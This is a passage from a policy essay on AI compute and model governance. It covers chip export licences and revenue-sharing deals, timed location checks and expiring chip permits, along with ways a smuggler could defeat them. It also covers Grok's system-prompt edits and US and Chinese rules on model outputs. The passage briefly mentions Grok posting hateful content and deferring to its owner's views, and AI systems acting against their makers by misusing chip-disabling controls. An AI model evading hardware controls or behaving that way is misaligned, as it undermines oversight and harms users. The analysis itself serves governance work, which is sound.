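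Under European competition law, the customer has to show that the supplier dominates its market, which usually takes a share of 40% or more. The largest share Akimitsu found in the use of leading models was 19%, although a court might define the market more narrowly than he did. If a model maker did become dominant, it would now find a refusal harder to defend. The older test, from a 1998 case about newspaper delivery, requires that the refused service be indispensable and that the refusal be likely to eliminate competition. In February 2025, in a case about Google's Android Auto, the EU's Court of Justice dropped the indispensability requirement for platforms that a company has built for others to use. A model sold to outside developers is much like such a platform. A supplier can still justify a refusal on security grounds, and OpenAI would have cited Musk's testimony for this.

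American courts presume that a company is free to choose its customers. The best-known exception is a 1985 Supreme Court case in which a ski company that ran most of the slopes in Aspen ended a profitable joint ticket with its only rival. OpenAI's plan for Cursor slightly resembles that case, since OpenAI would have given up paying business in a way that hurt a competitor, but OpenAI has nothing like a monopoly.

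Microsoft's position in office software is stronger, and regulators have more grounds to act there. Britain's competition authority is investigating the company's business software and could set rules for how it treats customers. MLex reports that Microsoft has urged the authority not to single it out, arguing that it faces strong competition, which AI is intensifying. In separate promises on cloud computing, Microsoft has told the authority that it will adopt in Britain any technical standards it adopts under the Data Act, which should make it cheaper for customers to leave.

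None of this helps a customer under sanctions. Since 1996 the EU has had a "blocking statute" that forbids European companies to obey certain American sanctions, but the sanctions on the ICC were not on its list when Khan lost his email. Adding them would force Microsoft's European subsidiaries to break either European or American law.

A general duty to supply would have protected Khan and Nayara, but it would also have obliged Microsoft to go on storing the intercepted calls. It seems better to require suppliers to give notice, reasons and time to retrieve data, and to let them act faster where delay would do serious harm. OpenAI gave 76 days' notice to a company whose owner it openly distrusted, so suppliers can evidently tolerate notice of that length. But when a supplier is right to cut a customer off, notice can give the customer time to move the material elsewhere. According to The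 Guardian, the intercepted calls began to leave Microsoft's Dutch data centre within days of the newspaper's article, weeks before Microsoft disabled anything.

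## AI chips: export licences, location checks and remote disabling

Microsoft could close a customer's account because it ran the service. A company that sells a chip loses that control on delivery, and the buyer can run the chip in any data centre with enough power and cooling. The United States has therefore controlled AI chips mainly through export licences. Smugglers have evaded these on a large scale, and Congress is close to requiring a way to check where a chip is after export. Some researchers also want chips that slow down or stop when a permit runs out.

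### Why governments can control chips at all

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, list four properties that make computing power easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI. Outsiders can detect the training of a large model, because it takes thousands of chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of electricity. Whoever has a chip can exclude other people from using it, whereas nobody can call back a file once others have copied it. Anyone can count chips and look up their speed. Finally, very few firms make them. The researchers rate the ingredients and the finished model as follows:

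| | Computing power | Data | Algorithms | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | High |

These ratings are judgements, and the "medium" for excluding people from a trained model lumps hosted and open-weight models together.

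The four properties also fit large clusters better than single chips. An inspector can find a building with 50,000 accelerators, but a crate of servers on its way from Malaysia to Shenzhen looks like any other crate. Chip controls also work better on training than on use, because running a finished model for one customer takes far less hardware. Sastry and colleagues point out that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given ability every year, so a fixed limit slowly loses its effect.

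### A ban, a magnet deal and a 15% share

The H20 is a weakened accelerator that Nvidia made for China to stay within earlier US export limits. On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to send H20s there, and the company took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments (Nvidia, 2025). Officials cited the security risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. According to Mobile World Live, the requirement was to last indefinitely.

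In July the administration announced that it would approve the sales. Commerce Secretary Lutnick linked the change to a trade agreement with China on rare-earth magnets, as the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *'We negotiated a little deal'* (2025). The administration still did not issue the licences. According to the Tax Policy Center, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, reached an agreement with President Trump on 6 August. Five days later Trump, who had asked for 20%, confirmed that Nvidia and its competitor AMD would pay the government 15% of their revenue from chip sales to China.

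Treasury Secretary Bessent called the deal a "beta test" (Brady, 2025), and the White House conceded that it was still working out the legal side (Tom's Hardware). In late August Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that the government had expressed an "expectation" of 15% but had published no regulation requiring it. Fortune (2025) also quoted a company filing that warned of lawsuits over any such payment.

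A 15% payment does not stop an H20 from being used in a supercomputer. The administration may have sincerely changed its mind about the risk. Trump called the chip "obsolete", and Nvidia had long argued that Chinese developers should stay dependent on American hardware. A sincere change of mind would justify granting the licences, but it would not explain why the government charged for them.

### The H200 and a 25% duty

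In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25%. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the terms on 15 January. Officials used to refuse such licences by default, but now judge each application separately. The exporter must show that American customers will not wait longer for chips, that shipments to China will not exceed half of those for use in the United States, and that the buyer screens remote users. An independent laboratory must also test the chips in the United States before they go to China.

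TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so chips bound for China have to be shipped to the United States and then back across the Pacific. The day before the rule, Trump had put a 25% duty on imported chips within two narrow performance ranges. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* (2026) concludes that he was aiming at the H200 and one AMD chip. He exempted chips for nearly every use inside the United States, so importers pay only when the chips are going on to China. Importers can often reclaim the duty on goods they re-export, but not on these chips.

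Several of the conditions plainly serve security, but it is hard to explain on security grounds why the chips must pass through the United States. The laboratory is allowed to test just a sample from each batch, and that could have been done anywhere. Yet by default, officials still refuse to license any chip sent directly from Taiwan to China, so the whole batch has to make the detour. The Treasury could collect a duty only on chips that entered the United States.

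In *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, Dong (2026) argues that both charges are illegal. The Export Control Reform Act forbids any fee in connection with an export licence application, only Congress may impose taxes, and the Constitution bans taxes on exports. The government can answer that the 25% is an import duty under a separate trade law, and that the H20s were never on American soil. Dong, who works for a group of lawyers campaigning on the safety of science and technology, replies that the duty applies only because the government made the detour compulsory. If Dong is right, the charges were an example of capture, because the government used its licensing power for a purpose the statute forbids.

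The companies that paid had little reason to sue. Nvidia wanted the sales, and Dong expects that Nvidia's Chinese customers would rather pay more than lose the chips. Rival chip makers, cloud companies and states that tax Nvidia's profits might have the right to sue.

The duty hardly mattered as income. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. Even if the duty applied to the full sale price of every chip, it would have raised $600 million, about as much as the federal government collects in an hour. Leverage probably mattered more to the US government, as the magnet agreement suggests.

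But Beijing also had leverage, because it decides what may enter China. In February Nvidia had a licence for a small number of H200s but had earned no revenue from them. By May Commerce had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy the chips, with a limit of 75,000, apparently for each buyer. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reported that the companies held back on their government's advice, and that officials in Beijing worried about hidden vulnerabilities because the chips had passed through American territory, which let Washington collect its money.

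By November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China, according to Reuters reporting repeated in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. On 17 November, Kress announced that Nvidia had stopped shipping them, but gave no reason.

Congress has tried to limit the president's freedom to make such deals. In January a House committee voted 42–2 for a bill that would let Congress block a chip licence by joint resolution, much as it can with arms sales. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, agreed with a post complaining that the bill would handicap the president. A later version, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation chips, one generation beyond the H200, for at least 18 months. Congressional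 leaders have agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill.

### China's summons and Nvidia's reply

At the end of July 2025, just after the US government had agreed to let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip in China, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company. The regulator claimed that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could report their location and be shut down remotely. The suspicion had some basis, since members of Congress had introduced a bill in May that would require location checks, but the regulator appears to have published no technical evidence.

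Nvidia denied, in English and Chinese, that its chips contain backdoors, kill switches or spyware. In Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, its chief security officer, David Reber, also argued that such features should never exist. He wrote that a control built into every chip is a single point of failure and that hackers would look for it. Nvidia's processors run in hospital scanners and air-traffic radar systems as well as AI data centres. His example is the Clipper Chip, which the National Security Agency introduced in 1993 to encrypt communications while keeping a way in for the government. Researchers soon found serious flaws in it, and the possibility of government access put users off.

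Reber has a good point about single points of failure, but he doesn't distinguish a secret backdoor from a control that the buyer knows about and agrees to. Clipper's problems are mostly a reason to oppose access that lets someone read other people's messages, and a chip that reports its location reveals much less. Lawmakers could also exempt scanners and radar, and Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale and non-AI computing out of any such scheme. Nvidia also had a commercial motive, since it was trying to restart sales in China that week.

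Its denial could not settle the matter for Beijing anyway, because a buyer can test what a chip does but can hardly prove that it will never do something else. The Pentagon, which also feared a supplier it could not inspect, made the same complaint about Claude.

### What a timed reply can prove

A location check can time a chip's reply to work out the farthest away it could be, because no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server at a known address sends the chip a new random number for each check, so nobody can prepare the reply in advance. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the result back. The server measures how long the exchange took and checks the signature, which shows that the reply came from a holder of that key.

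The signal covers the distance twice, so if the round trip takes *t* seconds, the chip is at most *c* × *t* / 2 away, where *c* is the speed of light. For 10 milliseconds, that gives 300,000 km/s × 0.010 s / 2 = 1,500 km. Light in ordinary glass fibre travels about a third more slowly, which would put the chip within about 1,000 km. A cautious verifier uses the larger figure, because a smuggler might have a faster link, such as radio.

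Suppose a Malaysian data centre near Singapore has bought the chips, and a server in Singapore gets replies from them within 10 milliseconds. The chips can't be in Shenzhen, some 2,600 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. Relaying the messages through another computer would not help a smuggler, because delays only make a chip look further away than it is.

The check has several limits:

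- A slow reply proves nothing, since a congested network looks the same as a distant chip.
- One server gives a circle, which may cover several countries. Two or three servers narrow it down, but a few milliseconds will never separate the two sides of a border.
- A thief who extracts the secret key can put it in a cheap device near the server and move the chip anywhere.
- A chip that someone has unplugged, or that runs in a secure building without an outside connection, does not reply at all.
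- The reply shows where the chip is, but a user in Beijing may be renting it from abroad.

The US Commerce Department's November rule covers Chinese firms that rent chips abroad, but enforcing it requires customer records, which timing measurements cannot replace.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's own software

The Chip Security Act is the bill behind the Chinese suspicions. A House committee approved it by 42 votes to none in March 2026, days after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro over the smuggling of Nvidia chips. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), the committee's version does not require location tracking or remote disabling. The Commerce Department would have a year to require some "chip security mechanism" for exported chips, which could be software, firmware, hardware or regular audits at the buyer's site.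 Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that a buyer who knows when the auditors are coming can move things before they arrive. The objection is right, but a regulator could fix this with surprise visits.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in private "yeah, of course we can do this". This account relies on Foster's memory of a conversation. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to questions.

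Nvidia has since made the association's argument hard to defend. On 30 November it announced that "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies whose main business is renting out AI chips, would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of processors for US government audits. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that three days later the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed to add the Chip Security Act to the defence bill. The act still had to pass both houses and be signed by the president, though Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

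In 2025 Reber defended software that the user controls and can decline. Fleet Intelligence is still software, but Nvidia's neocloud customers abroad can no longer decline it. It will probably be most useful against honest but careless companies, because a smuggler who buys through a front company has no reason to leave it running.

### A chip that needs a permit

A location check tells officials that a chip has gone missing but does nothing to stop it working. An *offline licence* would. Sastry and colleagues describe the basic idea, in which a small processor on the chip holds a signed certificate that a regulator renews from time to time and the chip maker administers. A version that counts use could work as follows:

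1. The factory gives each chip a unique number and a public key, with which the chip can recognise the issuer's signature. The issuer keeps the matching private key.
2. The owner applies for a permit. The issuer checks where the chip is and who uses it, then signs a short file containing the chip's number, a serial number and an allowance, say 2,000 hours at full speed.
3. The owner loads the file onto the chip, over a network or from a memory stick. The chip never has to contact the issuer, so the method also works in a sealed building.
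4. The chip checks the signature and its own number, and it rejects any serial number it has already used, so nobody can load the same permit twice.
5. A counter in protected memory records use. It counts work rather than days because an owner can turn back the clock of a disconnected computer.
6. When the allowance is gone, the chip slows down or stops until it gets another permit.

A chip running constantly would use up 2,000 hours in 83 days, and one running half the time would take about 167. A smuggled chip would keep working until its last permit ran out. The scheme also depends on the firmware that reads the counter, since an owner who could install an older or altered version might skip the check. The chip therefore has to reject firmware that its maker has not signed.

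Short permits limit what smugglers gain, but also how long an honest customer can hold out against an issuer who refuses to renew. Installed chips now keep working when sales stop, and customers would lose most of that protection. If the company that hosts a hospital's model has 30 days left on its permits and needs six months to find other chips, the hospital loses its service for five months.

### Who holds the signing key

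Permits would turn the issuer's private key into a new chokepoint. Because Nvidia dominates the accelerator market, one key might come to control most of the world's new AI computing. Its holder would have power over machines that other people own.

The dangers differ according to what the key can sign:

| Design | If the holder refuses to act | If someone steals a key |
|---|---|---|
| Timed location check | The chip keeps working | With the secret key of one chip, a smuggler can hide that chip's location |
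| Expiring permit | Chips slow or stop as their permits run out | With the issuer's key, a thief can keep smuggled chips running |
| Remote stop command | The chip keeps working | With the issuer's key, a thief can stop chips that are in use |

Nvidia's warning about hackers applies most to the remote stop command. A thief with the key to that command could switch off data centres in an afternoon. A thief with a permit key could only extend chips' permits, which would defeat the export control but leave hospitals that rely on the chips running. However, if the issuer lost its only copy of a permit key, or an attack stopped it from signing new permits, every chip would eventually stop working. Sastry and colleagues also warn that hackers, or AI systems acting against their makers' wishes, could use a disabling mechanism to manipulate computing infrastructure. They suggest reserving remote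 enforcement for cases where the expected harm is extremely high.

Theft of the keys may be a smaller worry than a government ordering the rightful keyholder to act. Banks and certificate authorities have guarded valuable keys for decades, but they have had less success protecting customers from such orders. Anthropic made promises about future models before Commerce lifted its order on Fable, and Nvidia agreed to share its H20 revenue with the government. A foreign buyer would reasonably expect the same officials to use permit renewals as a bargaining tool.

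### Rules that several parties must approve

ARIA, a British government agency that funds speculative research, commissioned three reports on a design that would take this power away from any single issuer. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives an overview. In a *flexible hardware-enabled guarantee*, or flexHEG, a second processor beside the accelerator monitors the accelerator's work and can block anything that breaks a set of rules. A protective enclosure guards both processors against tampering. The rules might cap the size of a training run or allow a model to run only if it has passed certain tests.

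Under this design, the rules can change after the chip is sold, but only if several parties approve. The governments of the seller and the buyer might each hold a key, so neither could tighten the rules alone. A later section on quorum rules covers how many keyholders to require. If the keyholders disagree, ordinary rules stay as they were, but if the rules include a permit that all the parties must renew, any one of them can stop the chips by not renewing it.

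Sastry and colleagues had considered a similar idea in 2024, a "start switch" for large training runs that several parties would control. They compared it to the locks on nuclear weapons that need more than one authorised person. They called the idea speculative and worried that every party with a veto would gain enormous power over technical progress. These parties would also have to know enough about a training run to judge it, but developers treat those details as trade secrets.

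Petrie and Aarne wrote in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (April 2025) that mechanisms of this kind could be deployed by 2027. They considered changing software, firmware or the chip itself, and adding hardware to existing machines. Software and firmware changes would presumably come first and be the easiest to defeat, while a new chip takes years to design. A 2027 date now looks optimistic for anything beyond the simplest versions. The Chip Security Act is much less demanding, yet if it passes this December, Commerce will have until the end of 2027 just to require its mechanism.

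Even with several keyholders, whoever designs or makes the chip could add a hidden way round the rules. A buyer in Beijing would therefore need a way to check the hardware. Publishing the design would help, but the buyer would still have to confirm that the delivered chip matches it.

### Smuggling and Chinese chips

The main argument for building controls into chips is that paperwork has failed to stop smuggling. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle AI chips worth billions of dollars to China, and an earlier case concerned shipments through Thailand and Malaysia. Courts have not yet tested all of these charges. The office of Senator Mike Rounds, who sponsored a bill to reward informants, cites reports of at least eight smuggling networks, each with deals above $100 million. Some chips reached Chinese military research institutions, according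 to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

Location checks would mostly help inspectors decide where to go. If 20,000 chips in a Malaysian data centre respond to the checks every week and 800 sold to a trading company next door have never responded, officials know to inspect the trading company. Rounds's bill would also pay informants 10% to 30% of any resulting fines. Neither method lets anyone switch off a working chip.

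Better technical controls could also make export rules less crude. Officials now refuse chips to whole countries because they can't see what a buyer does with them, and this affects university researchers as well as weapons laboratories. Sastry and colleagues suggest that regulators could instead limit how many chips can connect to one another at high speed, which would hamper the training of very large models without affecting most smaller uses. A buyer who would otherwise get no chips might well accept such a limit.

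Opponents reply that buyers will turn to Chinese chips. This is already happening in China, largely because Beijing wants it. The government supports Huawei, Cambricon and several newer chip makers, and it kept out most of the H200s even though Chinese companies were short of computing power. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* describes Huawei's Ascend 910C as behind Nvidia's chips but increasingly usable. Congress is about to forbid the sale of better American chips to China anyway, so Nvidia would lose few Chinese customers if those chips required permits.

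The objection has more force in India, the Gulf or Southeast Asia, where buyers can still choose, though for now they seem to have few alternatives. According to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), the investment bank Jefferies estimated that the November rule on remote access might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, but Kress expected no effect on total revenue because so many other customers were waiting. An executive has every reason to reassure investors, but a company with a queue of customers can still impose conditions that it couldn't if demand were weak. The queue will get shorter as Chinese factories improve, and data centres last long enough that their owners have reason to consider this now.

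On this evidence, location checks seem worth having because they are cheap, reveal little, and don't disable a chip that fails one. Expiring permits are much harder to justify while one government can decide alone whether to renew them. After European sanctions locked the Indian company Nayara out of its email, other Indian companies would want to know whose sanctions could stop their chips.

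## Grok's changed instructions and government rules on what models say

Editing a chatbot's system prompt changes what it tells people while the service keeps running, so the change can be harder to notice than a chip that stops working. Twice in 2025, changed instructions led Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to post racial conspiracy theories or antisemitism on the social network X, which xAI owned by then. Grok replies publicly there when users tag it, so outsiders could see both episodes. Governments have since become more interested in what models say about politics. The United States sets conditions for the models its government buys, and China sets them through regulation.

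### The edit of 14 May

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of Grok's account on X. For a few hours that day, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide", the largely unsupported claim that South Africa's white farmers are victims of an extermination campaign, in replies to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes one such reply to a question about the baseball player Gunnar Henderson's statistics.

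Reporters and users noticed at once, but xAI ignored press questions for more than a day, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, and someone deleted many of the replies. xAI then wrote in a short statement, reproduced in full in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, that the edit had directed Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic", bypassed the company's code review and broken its policies. The statement did not include the name of the person who made the edit, the edit's text or when it ended.

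The company promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It also promised to add checks so that no employee could change a prompt without review, and to have a team watch Grok's answers around the clock.

A similar edit had come to light in February, when Grok's instructions told it to ignore sources that accused Musk or President Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, blamed an employee who had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation. So by xAI's account, one employee could rewrite the instructions for every user, and this happened twice in three months.

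If xAI's account is true, the May edit was capture, because it broke the company's rules. When a journalist asked Grok whether Musk was the culprit, it replied that he "wouldn't need to sneak around like some intern". That reply is not evidence of who edited the prompt, but it is correct about Musk's authority. If he had openly ordered the same edit, it might not have broken any rule.

### Sixteen hours in July

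In early July xAI changed Grok's published prompt. Fortune (2025) reported that the new prompt instructed Grok to assume that some media information is biased, and that users soon noticed its answers moving to the right. The prompt also instructed Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it could support them. On 8 July Grok's account praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported that xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line the same day.

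Days later, xAI apologised and blamed different text. According to its statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update to a program upstream of the chatbot restored a set of discarded instructions at about 11 p.m. on 7 July. Staff saw the bad replies the next morning and ran *ablations*, tests that remove one part at a time to find which part causes an effect. They identified three lines. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend the politically correct, another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the last told it to reply like a human and be engaging. As a result, Grok joined in when a thread was hateful. The update was active for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. on 8 July, when xAI took the account's replies offline.

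xAI did not say who wrote the update or whether anyone reviewed it. Whoever could change that upstream program could evidently change Grok's instructions without touching the prompt that xAI had put on GitHub. This looks more like an accident than capture, but someone could use the same route deliberately.

In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, the software developer Simon Willison pointed out that the line about offending people does not appear in the published history. People who read the published prompt and blamed its "politically incorrect" line had probably blamed the wrong one. xAI seems to have made the same mistake at first, since it later restored that line, as Tech Edition's *Grok chatbot now barred from referencing Elon Musk or calling itself Hitler* reports. xAI's final explanation is plausible, but nobody outside the company can repeat the ablations.

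### One edit, every user

The same system prompt precedes every conversation, so an edit to it affects the next answer to every user. The edit needs no training or extra chips. One person can make it in a minute, and nothing forces that person to test it first. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute told PolitiFact that "a single sentence can fundamentally change the way these systems respond".

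The effect of such an edit is hard to control, however. The person behind the May edit presumably wanted a certain answer when people asked about South Africa, but that answer appeared in threads about baseball. People noticed the edit mainly because it was so clumsy. A better-written instruction would have changed only the answers on South Africa, and few readers would have had anything to compare them with. Grok's replies were also public, so strangers could compare screenshots. In the hospital example, each doctor sees only their own patients' summaries, so an edit that removed one drug's side effects from every summary could last for months.

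Fine-tuning takes more people and time than editing a prompt. Staff have to write or collect examples, run the training, test the result and replace the old model. Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on woke* describes an xAI project on "political neutrality" that began in late 2024. Workers asked Grok difficult questions about subjects such as feminism and socialism, adjusted its answers and watched for political correctness. More insiders know about a project like this than about a late-night prompt edit, which gives some protection against an employee acting alone. But fine-tuning is harder for outsiders to detect, because users can sometimes get a chatbot to reveal its prompt, while nobody can read altered weights as text. A later section covers training that someone hides on purpose.

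### How far Grok's answers moved

In September 2025 the New York Times measured how xAI's edits had changed Grok's answers. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* explains that reporters used 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago. They asked Grok each question repeatedly through its API, the interface that other companies' programs use, and supplied the system prompts that xAI had used at different times.

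FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) reports that by 11 July, the updates had shifted Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions, especially those about government and the economy. Its answers had shifted to the left on about a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion.

That means the answers to at least 21 of the 41 questions moved right and about 14 moved left. If each of those 35 had been equally likely to move either way, 21 or more would have moved right about one time in six, so the count is fairly weak evidence of an overall shift. The division by subject is harder to explain by chance, and it suggests that xAI could change Grok's politics quickly but not precisely.

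The method isolates the effect of the published prompts, so it would miss the effects of changes made through training and of unpublished instructions like those xAI blamed for the antisemitic posts. Survey questions also differ from the arguments people have with Grok on X. Nobody can now repeat the test on the same models, because xAI withdrew Grok 3 and the original Grok 4 from its API on 15 May 2026, with two weeks' notice, as Willison (2026) complained.

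Other tests measured where Grok stood politically rather than how it had moved. Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* reports that Americans rated Grok the most left-wing on contentious questions among the major models released by late summer 2025. In a 2026 Washington Post test, described in The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model but still gave purely left-leaning answers more often than purely right-leaning ones. These results are compatible with the Times's, since a model can move to the right and still be on the left.

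### What became of xAI's promises

xAI kept its promise to publish prompts for a while. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, credited it in November 2025 with regular releases covering Grok 4, Grok 3 and the account on X (Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025)). But at the end of May 2026, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page that tracks the GitHub collection, showed no change for six months. In that time xAI had launched Grok 4.20. It may have run the new model on an old prompt, but more likely it had stopped publishing. In 2026 Willison called Anthropic the only major AI company that publishes the prompts of its chat products.

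Outsiders can't check whether xAI keeps its promise to review changes to Grok's instructions. The July update came less than two months after xAI announced the new checks, and it either skipped them or passed them.

Monitoring has a poor record. In July, Grok kept posting until mid-afternoon, hours after staff had noticed the problem. Around the following New Year, users got Grok to produce sexualised images of real people, including children. Masnick and Bode (2026) recount that Musk joined in by having Grok make an image of him in a bikini, and only later warned that people who made illegal images would face consequences. Employees who monitor a chatbot are in a weak position to stop a trend their employer is publicly enjoying.

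### What a published prompt leaves out

Publishing prompts still does some good. It let the Times recreate old versions of Grok, and an employee who wants to slip in a political instruction has to reckon with strangers reading it. A company can also publish a prompt at almost no cost, though it gives up a little secrecy and helps people who want to get around the instructions. But a published prompt leaves out a good deal:

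- *Text from other software.* The instructions behind the antisemitic posts entered through a separate program. xAI also copied its prompts to GitHub by hand, so the public version could differ from the one in use.
- *Habits from training.* In July 2025 xAI found that Grok 4, when asked for its opinion, sometimes searched for what Musk had said and adopted his view. xAI's explanation was that the model reasoned its way there from knowing who had built it. Willison (2025) shows the remedy, a new line requiring "independent analysis".
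- *Tools and filters.* Anthropic's published prompts left out the descriptions of the tools that Claude can use, as the Future of Life Institute noted in July 2025. The prompt doesn't show what a safety classifier blocks either.
- *Other operators' prompts.* A hospital's assistant may run on instructions from a software firm that has promised to publish nothing.

Willison proposed that xAI's system should automatically publish each prompt when it takes effect. This would prevent accidental omissions, but readers would still have to trust that the published prompt is the one running. Public records of released software, which a later section covers, are one way to check.

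### Washington and Beijing set conditions

On 23 July 2025, about two weeks after the antisemitic posts, Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". *Truth-seeking* means being accurate and admitting uncertainty. *Ideological neutrality* means developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The White House budget director gave agencies their instructions in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, and the Pentagon followed with contract language in October 2026.

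China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* have applied since 15 August 2023 to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold "core socialist values", and the measures forbid, among other things, content that incites subversion or harms national unity.

| Rule | What the supplier must change | What it must disclose | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
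| Vought's memo | The model must meet the two principles | Usage policy, a summary of the model or its data, user guides and a channel for complaints; if the agency asks, also system prompts, filters, bias tests and changes made for foreign governments | The agency can end the contract |
| GSA clause | "Reasonable efforts" to make answers accurate and objective | Within seven days, changes that materially increase bias, weaken safeguards or make answers worse | The government can suspend use at any time |
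| Pentagon guidance | Correct answers that break the principles | Similar documents, and a reply to complaints within 15 business days | Grounds for contract action |
| China's measures | Stop banned content, retrain or otherwise fix the model | A security assessment and a filing on the algorithm for services that can influence public opinion; details of training data for inspectors | Warnings, then suspension of the service |

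### The American conditions

The case for the American rules is that a customer may decide what it buys. Trump's order says the government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace" (Federal Register, 2025). One of its examples, which few buyers would want, is a model that refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made them for other races. Vought also told agencies to avoid demanding weights where they can, and his memo expires after two years unless his office extends it. The rules also exempt judgments that the user can readily see, which gives suppliers a reason to publish their prompts.

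It is hard to decide what counts as neutral. FedScoop's *OMB lays out requirements for agencies to prevent 'woke AI'* (2025) reports that Stanford researchers called true political neutrality in AI "theoretically and practically impossible". Given the Washington Post's results, a strict official could reject nearly every model on sale, including Grok. An official with a grudge could use the same results against one supplier and ignore them for the rest. Anthropic's experience gives suppliers reason to take this risk seriously.

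The principles should also apply to a slant to the right. In March 2026 an xAI spokesperson told Fox News that Grok 4.20 was "the only non-woke AI in existence" (*Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*). The same article describes Grok answering "yes" when asked whether Trump was right to strike Iran. A developer who trained a model to give that answer would seem to have encoded a partisan judgment. A good test of the policy would be whether any agency ever objects to such an answer.

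GSA has responded to some of the criticism. Its first draft, in March 2026, would have barred models from refusing requests because of a supplier's own policies, according to Mondaq's *GSA's New AI Clause*. That was close to extending the Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses" to other agencies. The clause it issued in the autumn mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles", as FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports, but keeps a right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, said in FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’* that she did not know what that meant. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the shorter text left less room for political abuse and welcomed the power to suspend a model that misbehaves.

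The rules would do little about another Grok incident. System prompts are on Vought's list of optional disclosures, so an agency may never see them. Grok's July instructions ran for 16 hours, but GSA's suppliers have seven days to report a change, and the Pentagon's have 15 business days to answer a complaint (MeriTalk, *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*). Hickok (2026) also objects that the memo lets vendors evaluate themselves and barely examines existing contracts.

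### The Chinese conditions

China's rules reach much further, because a company that refuses them can't lawfully offer its model to the Chinese public. Under a technical standard from February 2024, a supplier needs at least 500 test questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those in a test. The supplier also needs at least 500 questions that the model should not refuse, on subjects that include China's political system and history, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of these. A supplier therefore has to make the model give acceptable answers about politics and can't just block every question on the subject.

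Some of this is easy to defend. The measures also cover discrimination, privacy and false information, and they exempt models that a company develops without offering them to the public. The numerical targets are clearer than "unsolicited ideological content", so a supplier can test its model before an official does. But much of the testing measures agreement with the Communist Party, and clear targets make this control more effective. The state writes the list of banned content and judges compliance, and a supplier is unlikely to get an independent court to overrule it. Suppliers send their filings and training details to officials, who must keep trade secrets confidential. A student in Chengdu who gets a bland answer about 1989 doesn't learn whether the cause was missing data, a filter or deliberate training.

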